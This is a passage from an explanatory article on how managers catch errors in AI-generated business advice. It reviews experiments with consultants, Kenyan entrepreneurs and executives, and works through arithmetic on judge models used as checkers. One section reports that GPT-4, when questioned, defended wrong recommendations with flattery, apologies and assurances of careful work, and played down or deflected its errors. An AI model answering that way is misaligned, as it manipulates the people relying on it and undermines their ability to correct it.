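| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

In the two GPT-4 groups combined, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower than without AI. Among consultants who would have been right alone, GPT-4 misled about one in six of those given only GPT-4 and nearly three in ten of those who also had the training, assuming it helped nobody to the right answer. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups is less certain, because chance would produce one at least that large about 8% of the time.

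If GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand to everyone, the consultants' hit rates were 71% and 60%. The true rates may be lower, because the model's answers vary and some consultants may have received a correct one. Others may have worked out the answer from the interviews without noticing that GPT-4 had missed anything. The experiment also does not measure a false-alarm rate, because the researchers chose a case in which the advice would be wrong.

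The coherence scores came from consultants and business students who judged how clear and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing the right answer. In the group without AI, correct recommendations scored about 0.6 points higher than wrong ones, so a better argument was a weak sign of a correct recommendation. Among consultants who used GPT-4, the gap was only about 0.1 points, according to a rough calculation from the published estimates. Both gaps are imprecise because few consultants without AI were wrong. Still, a senior manager reviewing a junior colleague's memo can't safely assume that a well-argued recommendation rests on careful analysis.

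The other 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe and planned its launch, and graders rated their work about 30% higher when they had GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged frontier" for this pattern, in which AI can help with one task and do harm on another that looks equally difficult to a person. Each consultant worked on only one kind of task, so the experiment didn't test whether the same person would trust the model more on the shoe task than on the brand task.

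These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, and several generations of much stronger models have followed. A current model might well combine the spreadsheet and the interviews correctly. The evidence that AI can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive may stay relevant longer, because it doesn't depend on which cases a model gets wrong. The consultants were early in their careers, and more experienced managers might have been harder to mislead.

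### Good advice for somebody else's business

The brand case had one right answer, and the consultants had everything they needed to find it. Advice to a business owner is often harder to judge, because the same suggestion can help one firm and hurt another.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 people who ran small businesses in Kenya, from fast-food shops to poultry farms. Half were randomly given an assistant based on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp, and the rest received business guides. The assistant usually replied to a question with three to five suggestions. Its only information about a business was what the owner had typed.

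The assistant had no detectable effect on average. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. After Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several results, the loss and the difference between the two groups remained statistically significant at the 5% level, but the gain did not.

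Struggling and successful owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. A statistical model used to predict an owner's group from her messages was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The groups differed in which suggestions they adopted. When describing recent changes, about 51% of struggling owners with the assistant mentioned advertising or cutting prices, compared with about 39% of those without it. Successful owners more often described changes that suited their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

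A shop owner can't tell from the wording of a suggestion to cut prices that it is wrong for her shop. Suppose she sells 100 bottles of detergent a week at 200 shillings each, and each bottle costs her 150 shillings, so her weekly profit is 5,000 shillings. A 10% discount reduces the profit on each bottle from 50 shillings to 30, so she has to sell 167 bottles to earn as much as before. She may know that her regular customers won't buy two-thirds more detergent, but she has to do the calculation to see why that matters.

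This study is valuable because it measured what happened to real businesses over about two months. It doesn't show how often owners spotted bad advice, because nobody knows which of the suggestions they received would have harmed them. The reason for the difference in performance is also less certain than the difference itself. In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues thought struggling owners did worse because they sought help with harder tasks, but they dropped that explanation after comparing the questions more closely. Most of the owners were young and had been in business for only a year or two, so managers with more experience or with colleagues to consult may choose better.

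### Executives who forecast a share price

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment published by Harvard Business Review. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and privately forecast the price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question with colleagues in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone. Everyone could then revise their forecast.

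In one study, managers who used ChatGPT raised their price forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the other group's revised forecasts proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

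The accuracy result is weak evidence, despite the number of participants, because they all forecast the same event. If Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the people who consulted ChatGPT would have looked better informed. The experiment also had no group that revised its forecasts without advice. However, the experiment does show that the two kinds of consultation moved people in opposite directions.

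Other research suggests that the optimism was not just an accident of that month. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) used language models to forecast returns from past returns and price charts. The models gave too much weight to recent performance, even though shares that have just risen tend to fall back a little in the short term. Their forecasts were also optimistic compared with both past and later returns.

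An executive could have suspected this error without knowing what would happen to Nvidia, because the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no current market data. That was a good reason to give its forecast little weight. Asking a model about its own biases would probably have been less useful. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Green, reports that models can explain the biases economists have found in human investors and still show the same biases in their forecasts. Rewording the request reduced the problem only modestly.

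### Questioning the model

Managers who doubt a colleague's advice usually ask how he reached it. If he has made a mistake, he may hesitate or find it while explaining. Many people check a language model in the same way.

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes research by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues, who recorded 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees. The employees used GPT-4 to decide which of an invented company's clothing brands deserved investment. Many of them asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestion.

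When consultants questioned GPT-4, it tended to keep its original conclusion and add support for it, at first with statistics and other information. If a consultant pressed further, its replies included apologies, flattery and assurances about how carefully it had worked, but still reached the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments. Some replies described an error as minor, and one suggested that the consultant had not supplied any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to abandon their own expert judgement.

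Questioning a model reveals an error only if the model responds differently when it is wrong. Suppose a manager thinks a piece of advice is 80% likely to be right, and the model stands by it when questioned. If the model stands by 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, her estimate should rise to 93%. If it instead stands by 90% of its wrong answers, her estimate should rise only to 81%. She will become much too confident if she treats each new paragraph of the model's defense as independent evidence.

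A model that changes its answer whenever a manager objects doesn't help her find errors either. It withdraws right answers as readily as wrong ones, so the change doesn't show whether the first answer was wrong.

The research describes GPT-4's replies in detail, but it doesn't establish how often those replies led a consultant to drop a correct objection. Newer models may also respond differently. The advice to check claims outside the conversation is sensible with any model, because the check then depends on something the model did not write. For example, a consultant could ask which interview supports a claim about a brand, then read that interview herself.

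Asking the same question in several ways can also help, because if the answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the advice is right, because every answer could contain the same error. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested four models on stock recommendations, using a simple question, a structured one, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The recommendations had recurring failures, including financial misconceptions and outdated information.

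### Counting the errors that people find

None of these studies planted errors in some pieces of advice and left others sound, so none measured detection directly. There seems to be no good estimate of how often managers using 2026 language models catch wrong advice, or how often they flag sound advice as wrong.

The closest evidence is that the online workers who checked greenhouse-gas figures caught most wrong digits but missed most errors that involved the reporting rules. Managers may know the rules of their own business better, but much of the advice they receive is harder to check than a figure in a table. The "AI employee" experiment had managers look for errors but mainly measured the effect of the label.

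A realistic test would be expensive. If half the memos contained errors, managers would be more suspicious than they are at work. If one in 50 did, researchers would need 1,500 memos to observe how managers handled 30 errors. They would also need to include different kinds of error, because a manager who notices that a column doesn't add up may still miss a wrong assumption about her customers when the arithmetic is correct.

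### Stronger models

Language models are improving quickly, which should leave managers with fewer errors to find. That is a good reason to use a better model, but the remaining errors may be the ones people are worst at spotting.

Suppose that in 1,000 answers an older model misreads a figure 70 times and misapplies a rule 30 times, while a newer model misreads a figure 5 times and misapplies a rule 20 times. These counts are invented. The table assumes that a reviewer catches 82% of the misread figures and 31% of the misapplied rules, the same rates as the online workers.

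| In 1,000 answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 25 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 67 | 10 |
| Errors she misses | 33 | 15 |
| Her hit rate | 67% | 41% |
| Highest false-alarm rate at which she reduces errors | 7.4% | 1.1% |

The firm is better off with the newer model because fewer errors get through. But the reviewer now reads 1,000 answers to catch 10 mistakes, and she will do more harm than good if she rejects more than about 10 sound answers. She also has less reason to read carefully, and her effort may decline, as it did among recruiters with a better model.

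A manager can't tell from a low average error rate alone whether to rely on a particular answer. A firm might accept 15 undetected errors in 1,000 product descriptions but not one in a decision to buy a competitor. The average may not apply to such an unusual decision, because other people chose the questions used to measure it. The firm would do better to identify the few facts the decision depends on and have someone verify them, even if the rest of the advice looks good.

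### A second model as the checker

A firm can also use a second model to check the advice for errors before a manager sees it. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues recommend this, according to Walsh, who describes "judge agents" that criticise other models' output and raise counterarguments. The recommendation goes beyond their evidence, which concerned consultants questioning GPT-4.

A checker could be useful when the error is visible in the documents. In the brand case, one set up to compare the spreadsheet with every interview might have found the detail that GPT-4 missed. It also wouldn't slow down over a thousand memos. But it couldn't flag a discount that a Kenyan shop's customers would ignore unless somebody had given it that information about them.

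The model that checks a memo may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. If both tend to predict that a rising share price will keep rising, the second will approve the first one's forecast. Suppose 50 memos contain an error. A checker that catches 80% of them lets 10 through. If the checker shares the mistake in 30 of the 50 and catches 80% of the other 20, it lets 34 through, each with a second model's approval. A manager who takes that approval as independent confirmation will be less likely to look for the error herself.

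False alarms become a bigger problem as errors become rarer. If 50 of the 1,000 memos contain errors, and the checker catches 40 of them but also flags 5% of the sound memos, it will flag about 88 in total, and nearly half of its warnings will be correct. If a better model makes only 5 errors and the checker catches 4, with the same rate of false alarms, it will flag about 54 memos, and only about one warning in 13 will be correct. The manager has to pick out the 4 wrong memos from those 54, probably with a fluent argument on each side. If she learns to dismiss the warnings because most are mistaken, she will let through errors that the checker caught.
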